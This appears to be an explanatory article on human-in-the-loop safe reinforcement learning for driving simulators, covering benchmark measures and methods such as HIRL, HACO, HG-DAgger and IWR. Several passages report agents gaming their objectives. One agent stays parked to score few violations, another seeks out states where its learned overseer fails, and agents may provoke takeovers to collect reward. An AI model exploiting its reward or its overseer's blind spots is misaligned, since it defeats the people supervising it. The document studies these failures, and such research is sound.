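# Human-in-the-loop methods for safe reinforcement learning in driving simulators, and how they are benchmarked

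## Background: learning to drive by trial and error under supervision

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by acting and receiving a numerical reward for the result. An agent learning to drive this way tries out steering and acceleration, and some attempts end in collisions. In human-in-the-loop methods, a supervisor watches the agent while it learns and, like a driving instructor, can take the controls when it is about to do something dangerous. In most of these methods, the agent also learns from the supervisor's actions. Nearly all the work takes place in driving simulators, where researchers compare methods by the crashes during training and by how well the car drives alone afterwards.

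### Learning from reward

At each short time step, the agent observes a state $s$, chooses an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and the car moves to a new state $s'$. For a driving agent, the state might include the car's speed and heading, the distances to nearby objects and the direction of the next checkpoint. The action is a steering angle and some amount of acceleration or braking. The policy, $\pi$, is the rule that turns states into actions, and an episode is one drive from start to finish. The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that this assumption simplifies the mathematics.

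What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives 15 steps from now counts for 0.86 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, a common setting. Murphy also interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. Under that interpretation, a $\gamma$ of 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps, or ten seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second. A crash much further off than that has little effect on the agent's current choice.

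The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. With a good estimate of $Q$, the agent can drive by choosing in each state the action with the highest value. The Bellman equation makes $Q$ learnable from single steps: the value of an action must equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of what the agent does next. Each new step therefore supplies a target, and the agent moves its old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, write the update as

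$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma\, Q(s',\pi(s'))\big).$$

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the simulator of that name, gives agents a reward of one point per metre of progress, plus 0.1 times the car's speed divided by 80 km/h. At the end of the drive, the reward is 10 for arriving or −5 for crashing or leaving the road. Suppose the agent values "keep going" at 18 in some state, and the car then advances one metre at 40 km/h. The reward is $1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1.05$. If the agent values its next action at 20, the target is $1.05 + 0.99 \times 20 = 20.85$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises from 18 to 18.285. If the car had crashed instead, there would have been no future reward to add, so the target would have been −5 and the estimate would have fallen to 15.7. The drop reaches the states that led up to the crash only through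 further updates, so the agent usually needs many crashes before it brakes early enough.

### PPO, SAC and the problem of other drivers' data

A real driving task has too many states for a table of values, so neural networks represent both $Q$ and the policy. Two algorithms recur in this literature. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO adjusts the policy directly. It drives for a while with the current policy, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and makes good actions more probable and bad ones less so. It trains on the same batch of data several times, which could change the policy too much, so it clips the objective. Once a good action has become 1.2 times as probable as it was when the batch was collected, raising its probability further no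 longer increases the objective. PPO then collects a fresh batch with the new policy. Algorithms that need fresh data from the current policy are called on-policy.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains two kinds of network together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) added a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of action, so that the agent keeps exploring instead of settling early on one habit. SAC is off-policy, meaning it can learn from past steps. It stores them in a replay buffer as records of the form (state, action, reward, next state) and repeatedly draws random batches from it. This reuse reduces the amount of new driving the agent needs, which matters even more when a person has to supervise that driving. In a MetaDrive safety test with 500,000 training steps and a reward that penalized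 crashes, Li and colleagues found that SAC agents reached the destination in 80% of test drives and PPO agents in 21%.

An off-policy learner can in principle use anyone's experience, but another driver's is harder to learn from in practice. The Bellman update needs a value for the action the agent itself would take next. If the other driver never did anything similar in that state, the buffer has no data on that action, and the network's estimate may be wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues call this extrapolation error. Because the agent chooses actions with high estimated values, it tends to favor those that are overestimated. An agent that was driving would try such an action, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an agent that learns only from someone else's data can't test it.

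They showed the effect with a simulated hopping robot. Two agents trained at the same time, with the same algorithm and from the same growing buffer of experience, but only one of them chose the actions that filled it. The other did much worse in every trial. When they trained an agent on a million steps from an expert, it soon favoured actions the expert had not taken and failed to learn the task. Takeovers during training probably cause a milder form of this problem, because the agent still drives between them. But a good supervisor steps in just before the agent would have found out what its action led to, so those outcomes are missing from its experience.

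### Copying a driver

If records of good driving exist, an agent can learn by copying them, without a reward. Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict the driver's action from the state in which the driver took it, much as one would train a network to label photographs. The agent cannot crash during this training because it does not control the car.

When a network trained to copy a human driver makes a small steering error, the car ends up slightly nearer the kerb than the driver ever was. The network has no example of how to recover from there, so its next error is likely to be larger. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the agent reaches is called distributional shift. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that a copy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on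 the expert's own states can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 100 steps, errors that did not compound would average 0.1 per drive, while the bound allows 10. The square arises because the first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too.

In their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), the learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each state it reached, and the learner is retrained on all the data collected so far. With DAgger, the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ if the expert could have recovered from a mistake within a few steps. They tested it on steering in a kart-racing game, where bad early laps did no harm, but in a real car someone would have to be ready to brake.

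Results for plain cloning in MetaDrive vary widely with the data. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) cloned an hour of careful human driving, about 36,000 steps, in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, and the copy finished 1% of its test drives. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) used 250,000 steps from a trained policy in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, and their copy finished 57%. The two set-ups differ in more than the amount of data, but the second result shows that plain cloning does not always perform as badly as the first suggests.

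### Limits on cost, and why they still need crashes

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes safe reinforcement learning as the subfield that deals explicitly with safety constraints, both during and after learning. The usual framework has a reward that measures progress and a separate cost that counts harmful events such as collisions. The agent should find the policy with the highest expected return $J(\pi)$ among those whose expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ stays within a limit $d$.

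One could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each crash, a practice known as reward shaping, but then somebody has to guess the size of the penalty. The Lagrangian method learns it. The agent maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

and the multiplier $\lambda$, which may not fall below zero, goes up whenever the measured cost exceeds the limit and down whenever it is under. With a limit of 1 and a step size of 0.01, an agent that averages four collisions per episode raises $\lambda$ by 0.03 at each update. The penalty thus responds to violations that have already happened. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that policies along the way often break the limit, with costs that overshoot and then oscillate. They borrowed a fix from control engineering and made $\lambda$ respond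 also to the current size of the violation and to how fast it is changing, which damped the swings.

Whatever the value of $\lambda$, an agent that starts with no knowledge of driving can learn about collisions only by having them, because the cost is zero until something goes wrong. The limit also applies to the average cost over episodes, so a limit of 1 permits an agent that hits something on every drive. Li, Peng and Zhou counted safety violations over a million training steps in MetaDrive. SAC had about 2,760 with a fixed penalty and 1,840 with a Lagrangian multiplier; for PPO the figures were 24,340 and 11,640. The multiplier reduced violations by a third for SAC and about half for PPO, but both totals were still far too high to be acceptable on a road.

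### Adding a supervisor

Supervision changes what reaches the car. At each step the agent proposes an action $a_n$. The supervisor lets it through or replaces it with an action $a_h$ of its own. Writing $I = 1$ when the supervisor intervenes and $I = 0$ when it does not, the executed action is

$$\hat{a} = I(s,a_n)\,a_h + \big(1 - I(s,a_n)\big)\,a_n.$$

Suppose that in some state the agent would hold its lane with probability 0.7 and swerve with probability 0.3, and that the supervisor rejects the swerve and brakes instead. The car then holds its lane 70% of the time, brakes 30% of the time, and never swerves, even though the agent's policy has not changed. The buffer therefore records the combined driving of the agent and the supervisor. A low crash count during training also reflects both of them, so only a test without the supervisor shows how the agent drives by itself.

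The supervisor can be a person, who recognises danger without a written definition of it but tires and reacts late. In the human-supervised training of Li, Peng and Zhou, one person sat at a steering wheel for about 50 minutes and drove for roughly 8,300 of the 30,000 steps. The supervisor can also be a trained policy, which can do the job for as long as the experiment lasts. The policy that Peng and colleagues used takes over when the agent chooses an action that the policy itself would have been very unlikely to choose. However, somebody must first train such a policy, and the new agent's crash count excludes the crashes from that earlier training.

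A program with explicit rules needs even fewer resources, and its behaviour is easier to inspect. Formal shields, which come with mathematical guarantees, are one example. But simple rules can miss many dangerous situations. When Peng and colleagues used distance to other vehicles and to the road edge to determine when their trained policy should step in, the agent's success rate in later tests was 57%, compared with 85% with the probability criterion. They attributed the difference to the difficulty of listing every dangerous situation in advance.

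An override can prevent immediate harm, teach the agent, or both. To prevent harm, it only has to be timely and correct. For the agent to learn from it, the learning algorithm has to record what the supervisor did and infer something from it, for instance that $a_h$ was better than $a_n$ in this state. If the supervisor only blocks bad actions, the agent may keep proposing them indefinitely. It may even learn to provoke takeovers if it collects reward while the supervisor drives. Peng and colleagues therefore limit interventions, using the same Lagrangian method that others use to limit crashes.

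### Why simulators, and which ones

Trial and error takes a lot of driving. The reinforcement-learning agent that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) trained in *CARLA* practised for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of non-stop driving, which they considered a small amount by the standards of the field. Running even one instrumented car takes substantial money and staff, and some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. In a simulator, a crash only requires a restart. Researchers can also test every method on exactly the same roads and traffic, which is impossible on real streets.

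MetaDrive, the main simulator used to test the methods in this literature, builds its maps by randomly combining blocks such as curves, roundabouts and intersections, and fills them with rule-driven cars that react to the agent. Because it can generate unlimited maps, researchers can train agents on some and test them on others. Its graphics are deliberately plain so that it runs fast. Li and colleagues report 300 frames per second on an ordinary PC, with realistic vehicle physics. For safety experiments, the simulator scatters traffic cones and broken-down vehicles on the road and records a cost for each collision. The generated scenes in the 2021 version contain no pedestrians or cyclists.

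CARLA looks much more like a city. It runs on a commercial game engine and offers camera images, changing weather and pedestrians who may cross the road anywhere. Designers built its towns by hand. The first release had two towns, with 4.3 km of drivable road in total, and later versions have more. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used six maps from version 0.9.15. Peng and colleagues chose MetaDrive over CARLA because fixed maps make it hard to tell whether an agent has learned to drive or just memorized the town.

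## The MetaDrive safety test and its measures

Researchers have compared most human-in-the-loop driving methods in the safety environment of the MetaDrive simulator, but they have not always run the test in the same form, and scores with the same name sometimes count different things. This section describes the versions used in work on four methods. In expert-guided policy optimisation (EGPO), from Peng and colleagues, a trained policy supervises the agent. A person supervises it in Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), from Li and colleagues, and in proxy value propagation (PVP), which Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest method, RAIL, which combines a human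 supervisor with automatic shields.

### Roads, traffic and obstacles

MetaDrive builds each road network one block at a time. It picks a block type at random (a straight, curve, ramp, fork, roundabout, T-junction or crossroads) and randomly sets details such as lane width and curvature. Every block has stubs of road where others can attach. The program rotates the new block until one of its stubs meets a free stub on the existing network, and checks whether any lanes cross. If they do, it discards the block and tries another. After a set number of failures, it removes the previous block too and continues from there. The process ends when the map has as many blocks as the researcher asked for.

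Rule-driven cars then drive to their own destinations, following the car in front, changing lanes and braking in emergencies. In one mode, a car that finishes its trip reappears elsewhere, which keeps the traffic equally dense. In the other, cars wait at a junction until the agent arrives, so that it has to deal with as many of them as possible. The test gets harder as the safety environment scatters more cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles among the cars.

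In this test, the agent receives the state of its own car (speed, heading, steering, distance to the road edges), the positions of the next checkpoints on its route, which are about 50 metres apart, and a ring of distance readings, but no camera image. EGPO and HACO use 240 beams, each measuring the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, up to 50 metres. The readings alone therefore do not distinguish a cone from a parked car. Wasif and colleagues used 72 beams with a range of 60 metres. If the beams are spread evenly over a full circle, 240 beams are half a metre apart at a distance of 20 metres. With 72 beams the gap is 1.7 metres, so a cone could fit between two of them. The agent chooses a steering angle and an amount of acceleration or braking ten times a second.

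### When a drive ends, and what counts as a violation

In MetaDrive's ordinary environment, any crash ends the episode. In the safety environment, a car that hits a vehicle or an object drives on, because ending episodes too often would make training too hard to complete, according to the simulator's documentation page *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*. The episode ends when the car arrives, leaves the road or runs out of time. HACO's time limit was 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. A car can therefore collide several times in one episode and still reach its destination.

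Each collision adds 1 to the cost, whether the car brushes a cone or hits another car at speed. By default, leaving the road also adds 1. The simulator computes the cost at every time step, so scraping along a barrier for half a second can add 5. The PVP paper describes the total as a number of crashes, but by its definition the total counts time steps with a collision.

The published definitions of a violation also differ. Li and colleagues list collisions with traffic and obstacles for HACO. The PVP definition adds collisions with the sidewalk, and Wasif and colleagues count collisions or lane departures. A paper that mentions only collisions may have counted other events too. The EGPO paper lists crashes with vehicles, cones and warning triangles as cost events, yet one deliberately weakened version of its agent, which drove straight for the edge of the road on every test, had a cost of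 exactly 1.00 per drive. The simplest explanation is that leaving the road also incurred a cost of 1.

RAIL's version also differs in that its episodes end at the first collision. Some of the agents that Wasif and colleagues tested still averaged more than four violations per drive. Lane departures in which the car stayed on the road might account for the rest, but the paper gives no breakdown.

### Training scenes and held-out scenes

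Li and colleagues trained HACO on 50 scenes and tested it on 50 others. The PVP experiments used the same split, while EGPO used 100 training scenes and 50 test scenes. The supervisor is present only in the training scenes.

Keeping the test scenes separate from the training scenes helps prevent agents from scoring well by memorizing maps. In the original MetaDrive experiments by Li and colleagues, agents trained on a single map did far better on it than on new maps, but the gap narrowed as the number of training scenes grew. The held-out scenes come from the same generator as the training scenes, however, so they test agents only on new arrangements of familiar blocks, with traffic that follows the same rules.

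Choosing which version of an agent to report can weaken the separation between training and test scenes. In the PVP experiments, researchers tested the agent at several points in its training and reported the best result. If they used the held-out scenes to choose it, the reported score is somewhat too high. Wasif and colleagues used a separate validation split to choose which version to report.

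### Measures of the training run

**Training safety violations** are the total cost summed over training, with the supervisor present. The total depends heavily on how long training lasts. HACO's was about 30 over 30,000 steps, while SAC's, without a supervisor, was about 2,760 over a million steps. HACO's total was therefore about 90 times lower, but its rate per thousand steps was only about 2.8 times lower (1.0 against 2.8). Both comparisons are legitimate, since the total measures how much damage it took to produce the finished agent and the rate measures how risky training was per step.

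**Total data usage** is the number of steps used in training, whoever was driving. Reported totals don't all include the same data. Li and colleagues counted 50,000 steps for HG-DAgger, an earlier takeover method, including 30,000 steps of human driving recorded before the supervised training began. EGPO's total of roughly 200,000 steps excludes the data used to train the supervising policy.

**Human data usage** counts only the steps in which the person was in control, and the **takeover rate** divides that number by the total number of steps. The PVP paper calls this ratio the "overall intervention rate". Neither measure includes the effort of watching. Someone who drives for a quarter of a 50-minute session still has to pay attention for all 50 minutes. The rate also doesn't show how many times the person took over. 300 steps could be three interventions of ten seconds or sixty of half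 a second, and the second is probably more tiring. A falling rate usually means that the agent is improving, but the rate would also fall if the supervisor became tired or more tolerant.

### Measures of the finished agent

The **test return** is the sum of the rewards over a test drive, and most of it comes from the one point per metre. The speed term, 0.1 times the speed as a fraction of 80 km/h, looks like a bonus for driving fast, but over a whole drive it is nothing of the kind. At ten steps a second, a car travelling at $v$ km/h covers $v/36$ metres per step and earns a speed reward of $0.1 \times v/80 = v/800$. The reward per metre is

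$$\frac{v/800}{v/36} = 0.045$$

at any speed, because a faster car earns more at each step but needs fewer steps. A completed route of 300 metres is thus worth 313.5 points plus the reward for arriving, whether it took 30 seconds or 90. (In training, discounting still gives the faster car an advantage.)

Returns also depend on the length of the road, so the MetaDrive paper recommends the success rate for comparisons across many scenes. A higher return can come with a lower success rate. In the EGPO experiments, a copy of the expert had a higher return than a SAC agent with a Lagrangian multiplier (362 against 334) but arrived less often (57% of drives against 65%). The reward terms also vary. EGPO and HACO gave 20 points for arriving, while PVP gave 10.

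The **success rate** is the share of test drives that reach the destination. In HACO's version, a drive still succeeds if the car hits three cones on the way. Wasif and colleagues also require that the car not collide with anything or leave the road. In both versions, driving time doesn't matter as long as the car arrives before the time limit.

**Test safety violations** are the average cost per test drive. This measure excludes near misses and does not account for who caused a collision, how hard the impact was, or how far the car drove.

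Wasif and colleagues define the **disturbance rate** as the share of control steps in which acceleration exceeds a comfort limit. RAIL's rate of 0.0027 means about one such step every 37 seconds. They do not state the limit, so readers cannot compare this rate with those from other studies. The rate measures how smooth the ride is, so a car that brakes gently but still hits the car ahead would score well.

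### The same measures in CARLA

Several of these papers include a smaller test in CARLA, a simulator with hand-built towns. There the agent observes a top-down map of its surroundings, which an image-processing network interprets. Li and colleagues trained HACO in Town 1 and tested it in Town 2, so the streets were new to the agent. The PVP experiments used Town 1 for both training and testing, with random routes, so their results do not show whether the agent could drive in another town.

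Success rate, return and violations have the same names as in MetaDrive but different scales. In the HACO comparison, the PPO and HACO agents had the same success rate of 35% and nearly equal returns, 1,591 and 1,579, but PPO averaged 81 violations per drive and HACO averaged 12. The return barely reflected this difference. PPO's count is so high that it probably reflects how long the car was in contact with something more than how many times it crashed.

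PVP's main measure in CARLA is **route completion**, the distance travelled divided by the length of the route. It counts partial progress, so a PPO agent that never reached its destination still covered 24% of the route on average, although its success rate would be zero. However, an agent could average 90% completion and still crash at the last junction on every drive.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent trains for 20,000 steps, a little over 33 minutes. A person takes over for 5,000 of those steps, and the session's total cost is 18. The agent then drives alone on ten held-out 300-metre routes at a steady 36 km/h, or one metre per step. The reward is 1.045 points per metre, 10 for arriving and −5 for leaving the road. Collisions do not end the drive or affect the reward.

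| Test drive | What happens | Cost | Return | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Arrives without a collision | 0 each | 323.5 each | 100% |
| 6 | Clips a cone for one step, then arrives | 1 | 323.5 | 100% |
| 7 | Scrapes a parked car for four steps, then arrives | 4 | 323.5 | 100% |
| 8 | Leaves the road after 100 m | 1 | 99.5 | 33% |
| 9 | Leaves the road after 200 m | 1 | 204.0 | 67% |
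| 10 | Stops behind a broken-down car after 60 m and waits until time runs out | 0 | 62.7 | 20% |

Seven of the ten drives arrive. The cost comes to 7, or 0.7 per drive, and the returns add up to 2,630.7. The drives last 3,400 steps in total, 1,000 of them in drive 10. If acceleration exceeds the comfort limit in 17 steps, the disturbance rate is 17/3,400. The full row in a results table would be:

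| Training violations | Total data | Human data (takeover rate) | Test return | Test violations | Disturbance rate | Success rate | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 20,000 | 5,000 (0.25) | 263.1 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Much of this row depends on how the measures are defined. Counting only the two separate collisions lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.2. Counting every step in contact but no road departures gives 0.5. Under RAIL's rule for success, drives 6 and 7 fail and the success rate drops to 0.5. The 940 steps in which the car stood still improve the disturbance rate, which would be 0.007 without them. Ten drives is also a very small sample, since one more arrival would raise the success rate by 0.1.

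### Good scores from bad drivers

The 18 training violations in the example belong to the agent and its supervisor together. Peng and colleagues derive a limit for PVP that makes this explicit. Let $\kappa$ be the probability, at a given step, that the agent does something undesirable and the person lets it pass. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the person's own action is undesirable, and $\psi$ the takeover rate. The expected number of undesirable actions per step is then at most

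$$\kappa + \varepsilon\psi.$$

With $\kappa = 0.0007$, $\varepsilon = 0.0008$ and $\psi = 0.25$, the result is 0.0009 per step, or 18 over 20,000 steps. If the person catches every mistake, $\kappa$ is zero however badly the agent drives, and the result depends only on how often and how well the person drives.

Real runs have come close to this extreme. In Li and colleagues' tests of HG-DAgger, training produced only 38 violations, but the agent reached its destination on 4% of test drives. In the PVP paper's test of HACO, where the person used a gamepad, training produced 55 violations. The person drove 71% of the time, and the trained agent never reached its destination.

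Test violations have a different loophole, because a car that goes nowhere hits very little. HACO penalizes the agent when a takeover begins, and the penalty is larger the more the agent's action differed from the human's. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a flat penalty, the agent learned to stay at its starting point. It averaged 0.42 violations per test drive, fewer than any trained agent in their main comparison, and a success rate of zero. The full HACO agent had 0.79 violations and arrived 83% of the time. (Why a stationary car had any violations is unclear. Its return of 23 suggests that it did roll some twenty metres, or other cars may have run into it.)

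Slow driving has a similar effect. In the EGPO comparison, the copy of the expert had the lowest test cost, 0.13 per drive, but reached its destination on 57% of its drives. It averaged 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for the EGPO agent. Violations per kilometre would reveal the parked car, though perhaps not the slow one. The published tables give violations per drive, so it is safest to read them together with the success rate.

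### Testing with the shield on or off

Li and colleagues tested HACO without the human supervisor, and Peng and colleagues tested EGPO without its supervising policy, so the scores measure what the agent itself had learned. Testing without the supervisor is right if the finished car will not have one.

If an automatic shield stays in the car, it makes sense to test the agent and shield together, but the result describes the combination. In the worked example, a shield that corrected the steering near the road edge might prevent the failures in drives 8 and 9. The success rate would rise from 0.7 to 0.9, even though the agent would still steer toward the edge. A test with the shield off would still give 0.7, and researchers need both numbers to know how much of the safety comes from each part.

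Wasif and colleagues do not state whether RAIL's shields were on in its ordinary MetaDrive tests, but one of their results suggests that they were. When they removed the penalty for using the shields, success fell from 85% to 74% and average speed from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h, which they attributed to excessive shielding. If the shields were on, RAIL's score is for a shielded agent, while the HACO score beside it is for a method whose agent normally drives its tests alone.

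## Earlier methods that learn from human takeovers

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers developed several ways to use human takeovers in training, and later driving papers compare their own methods with these. The earliest method used the human only to prevent accidents. Its successors also copied the human's driving, and some learned from when the human took over.

### Blocking catastrophic actions

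In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent could learn a task without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training. In their scheme, HIRL (human intervention reinforcement learning), a person sees the agent's proposed action at every step. If the action is catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. The agent otherwise learns as usual and does not imitate the safe action.

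Nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps, so the person's decisions also serve to train a replacement. HIRL stores every state and proposed action with a label $y$, which is 1 if the person blocked the action and 0 if not. A neural network, the Blocker, outputs a probability $p$ that the person would block it, and training minimises the cross-entropy

$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The researchers then set a low threshold for blocking, so that the Blocker would rarely miss a catastrophe, though it would also stop some harmless actions. The Blocker then permanently replaces the person in overseeing the agent.

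The HIRL experiments used three Atari games, each with one outcome defined as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Two of the researchers oversaw the agents for about 4.5 hours, with the games slowed down. Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the rate of deaths in Road Runner fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

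Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment, which let it repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training images, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Training an agent to maximize reward can thus lead it to situations its supervisor handles badly. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

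They also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, but the agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the agent seems to have forgotten what it had learned about catastrophes when it kept training for long enough without one. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. This is an argument for leaving a shield in place after training.

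The cost of the human's time is the bigger obstacle for driving. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ the number of observations per catastrophic one. In Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would have a $\rho$ of around 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. So the better the agent is, the longer a person has to wait for the examples.

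A person could also avert every catastrophe in these games at the last moment. That is true of some driving accidents, but if a car enters a bend much too fast, it may be too late to prevent a crash by the time the danger is obvious. Saunders and colleagues expected HIRL to be less useful in such cases.

### Letting the human decide when to drive

DAgger, which trains the learner on an expert's actions in the states that the learner itself reaches, does make use of the human's skill. Its objective is

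$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\,\|\pi(s)-\pi_H(s)\|^2,$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human's policy and $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states that the learner visits. The difficulty is in getting a person to supply $\pi_H(s)$. DAgger tosses a weighted coin at each step and executes the expert's action with probability $\beta$, and the learner's otherwise. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that with $\beta=0$ the human is turning a wheel that has no effect on the car. With a higher $\beta$, control can change hands at every step. A driver may feel that as a lag in the steering and overcorrect, and the learner then copies the overcorrections.

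In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person watches the agent drive, takes over when the car enters a state that the person considers unsafe, steers it back to safety and returns control. During the takeover nobody else touches the controls. Only the human's steps enter the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, which begins with ordinary demonstrations. With squared error as the measure of imitation, each round of training is

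$$\mathcal{D}\leftarrow\mathcal{D}\cup\{(s,a_h): I=1\},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\arg\min_\theta\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|^2.$$

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a one-way, two-lane road where the agent had to weave between stationary cars, placed about every 30 metres in one lane or the other. Behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 human actions, and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. By the fifth, the human's share of control, $\beta$, had fallen to 0.44, and the researchers suspected that the human's actions had deteriorated as the human lost control of the car.

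Kelly and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a real car with simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat in the car while a second person, who could see the virtual road, drove with an extra steering wheel. Over about a kilometre of test driving per method, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. They warn that this is too little driving for firm conclusions, and a difference of one collision could easily be luck.

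HG-DAgger also estimates where the agent is likely to fail. The agent is an ensemble of networks, and Kelly and colleagues call the spread of the networks' outputs "doubt". The algorithm records the doubt at each takeover and averages the last quarter of the records to get a threshold. When Kelly and colleagues started the trained agent in states above the threshold, it collided 12 times as often per metre as when they started it in states below. They used the threshold only to evaluate the agent, but suggested that a future system could hand control to a more cautious program when doubt was high.

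### Keeping the agent's own steps

HG-DAgger discards everything the agent did between takeovers. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that this can make the next version of the agent worse. They argue that retraining on takeovers alone may change the agent's behaviour in situations where it was doing well, leading to mistakes that the human has never corrected.

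Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), keeps two datasets, $\mathcal{D}_I$ for the human's steps and $\mathcal{D}_R$ for the agent's own. Each training batch takes equal numbers from both and minimises

$$\|\pi_\theta(s_I)-a_I\|^2+\|\pi_\theta(s_R)-a_R\|^2.$$

If the agent drove for 9,000 steps and the human for 1,000, each human step counts nine times as much as an agent step. The second term trains the agent to imitate its own earlier actions, which keeps its behaviour steady outside the takeovers.

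Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on two simulated robot-arm tasks that fail after small errors. They chose these over driving, which they considered too forgiving because many different steering angles keep a car on the road. Operators watched the arm in a web browser and took over by moving a smartphone. On a coffee-machine task with three operators, the success rates were 52% for the starting policy, 65% after more full demonstrations, 70% with HG-DAgger and 88% with IWR.

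On the other task, threading a rod through a ring, HG-DAgger reached 75% and IWR reached 87% with one operator's data. The weighting mattered here, since keeping the agent's steps without it gave only 75%. IWR still reached 87% on threading and 86% on coffee when trained on the takeovers collected for HG-DAgger, so its advantage did not come from better data. Later papers ran both methods in MetaDrive, where their scores vary considerably between papers.

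The second term of IWR's loss treats the agent's steps just before a takeover as correct, even though they are usually the mistakes that caused it.

### What it means when nobody takes over

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) handles those steps differently. Spencer and colleagues presented it in a 2020 conference paper, *Learning from Interventions*, and extended it in a journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021). They assume that the human has a standard of "good enough" driving and takes over as soon as the agent falls below it. If the human lets the agent continue, they infer that its actions met the standard, even if the human would have driven differently.

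EIL learns a score $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and chooses the action with the lowest score. This $Q$ is a cost, so low values are good, and it does not predict future rewards as the usual action-value function does. The human's behaviour puts three constraints on it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_\theta(s,a)&\le B &&\text{for agent steps that the human let pass,}\\
Q_\theta(s,a)&> B &&\text{for agent steps shortly before a takeover,}\\
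Q_\theta(s,a_h)&< Q_\theta(s,a') &&\text{for human steps and every other action } a'.
\end{aligned}
$$

The value of the boundary $B$ is arbitrary, and the experiments used 0. Training penalises each violation by its size, with losses of $\max(0,Q_\theta-B)$, $\max(0,B-Q_\theta)$ and $\sum_{a'}\max(0,Q_\theta(s,a_h)-Q_\theta(s,a'))$ for the three cases, and minimises their weighted sum over all the data collected so far. For example, if the agent swerved just before a takeover and the swerve has a score of −0.3, the loss is 0.3 and training raises the score. If the human then braked, and in that state braking scores 0.2 and swerving −0.1, the pair adds another 0.3 to the loss, and training adjusts the scores until braking scores no higher than swerving.

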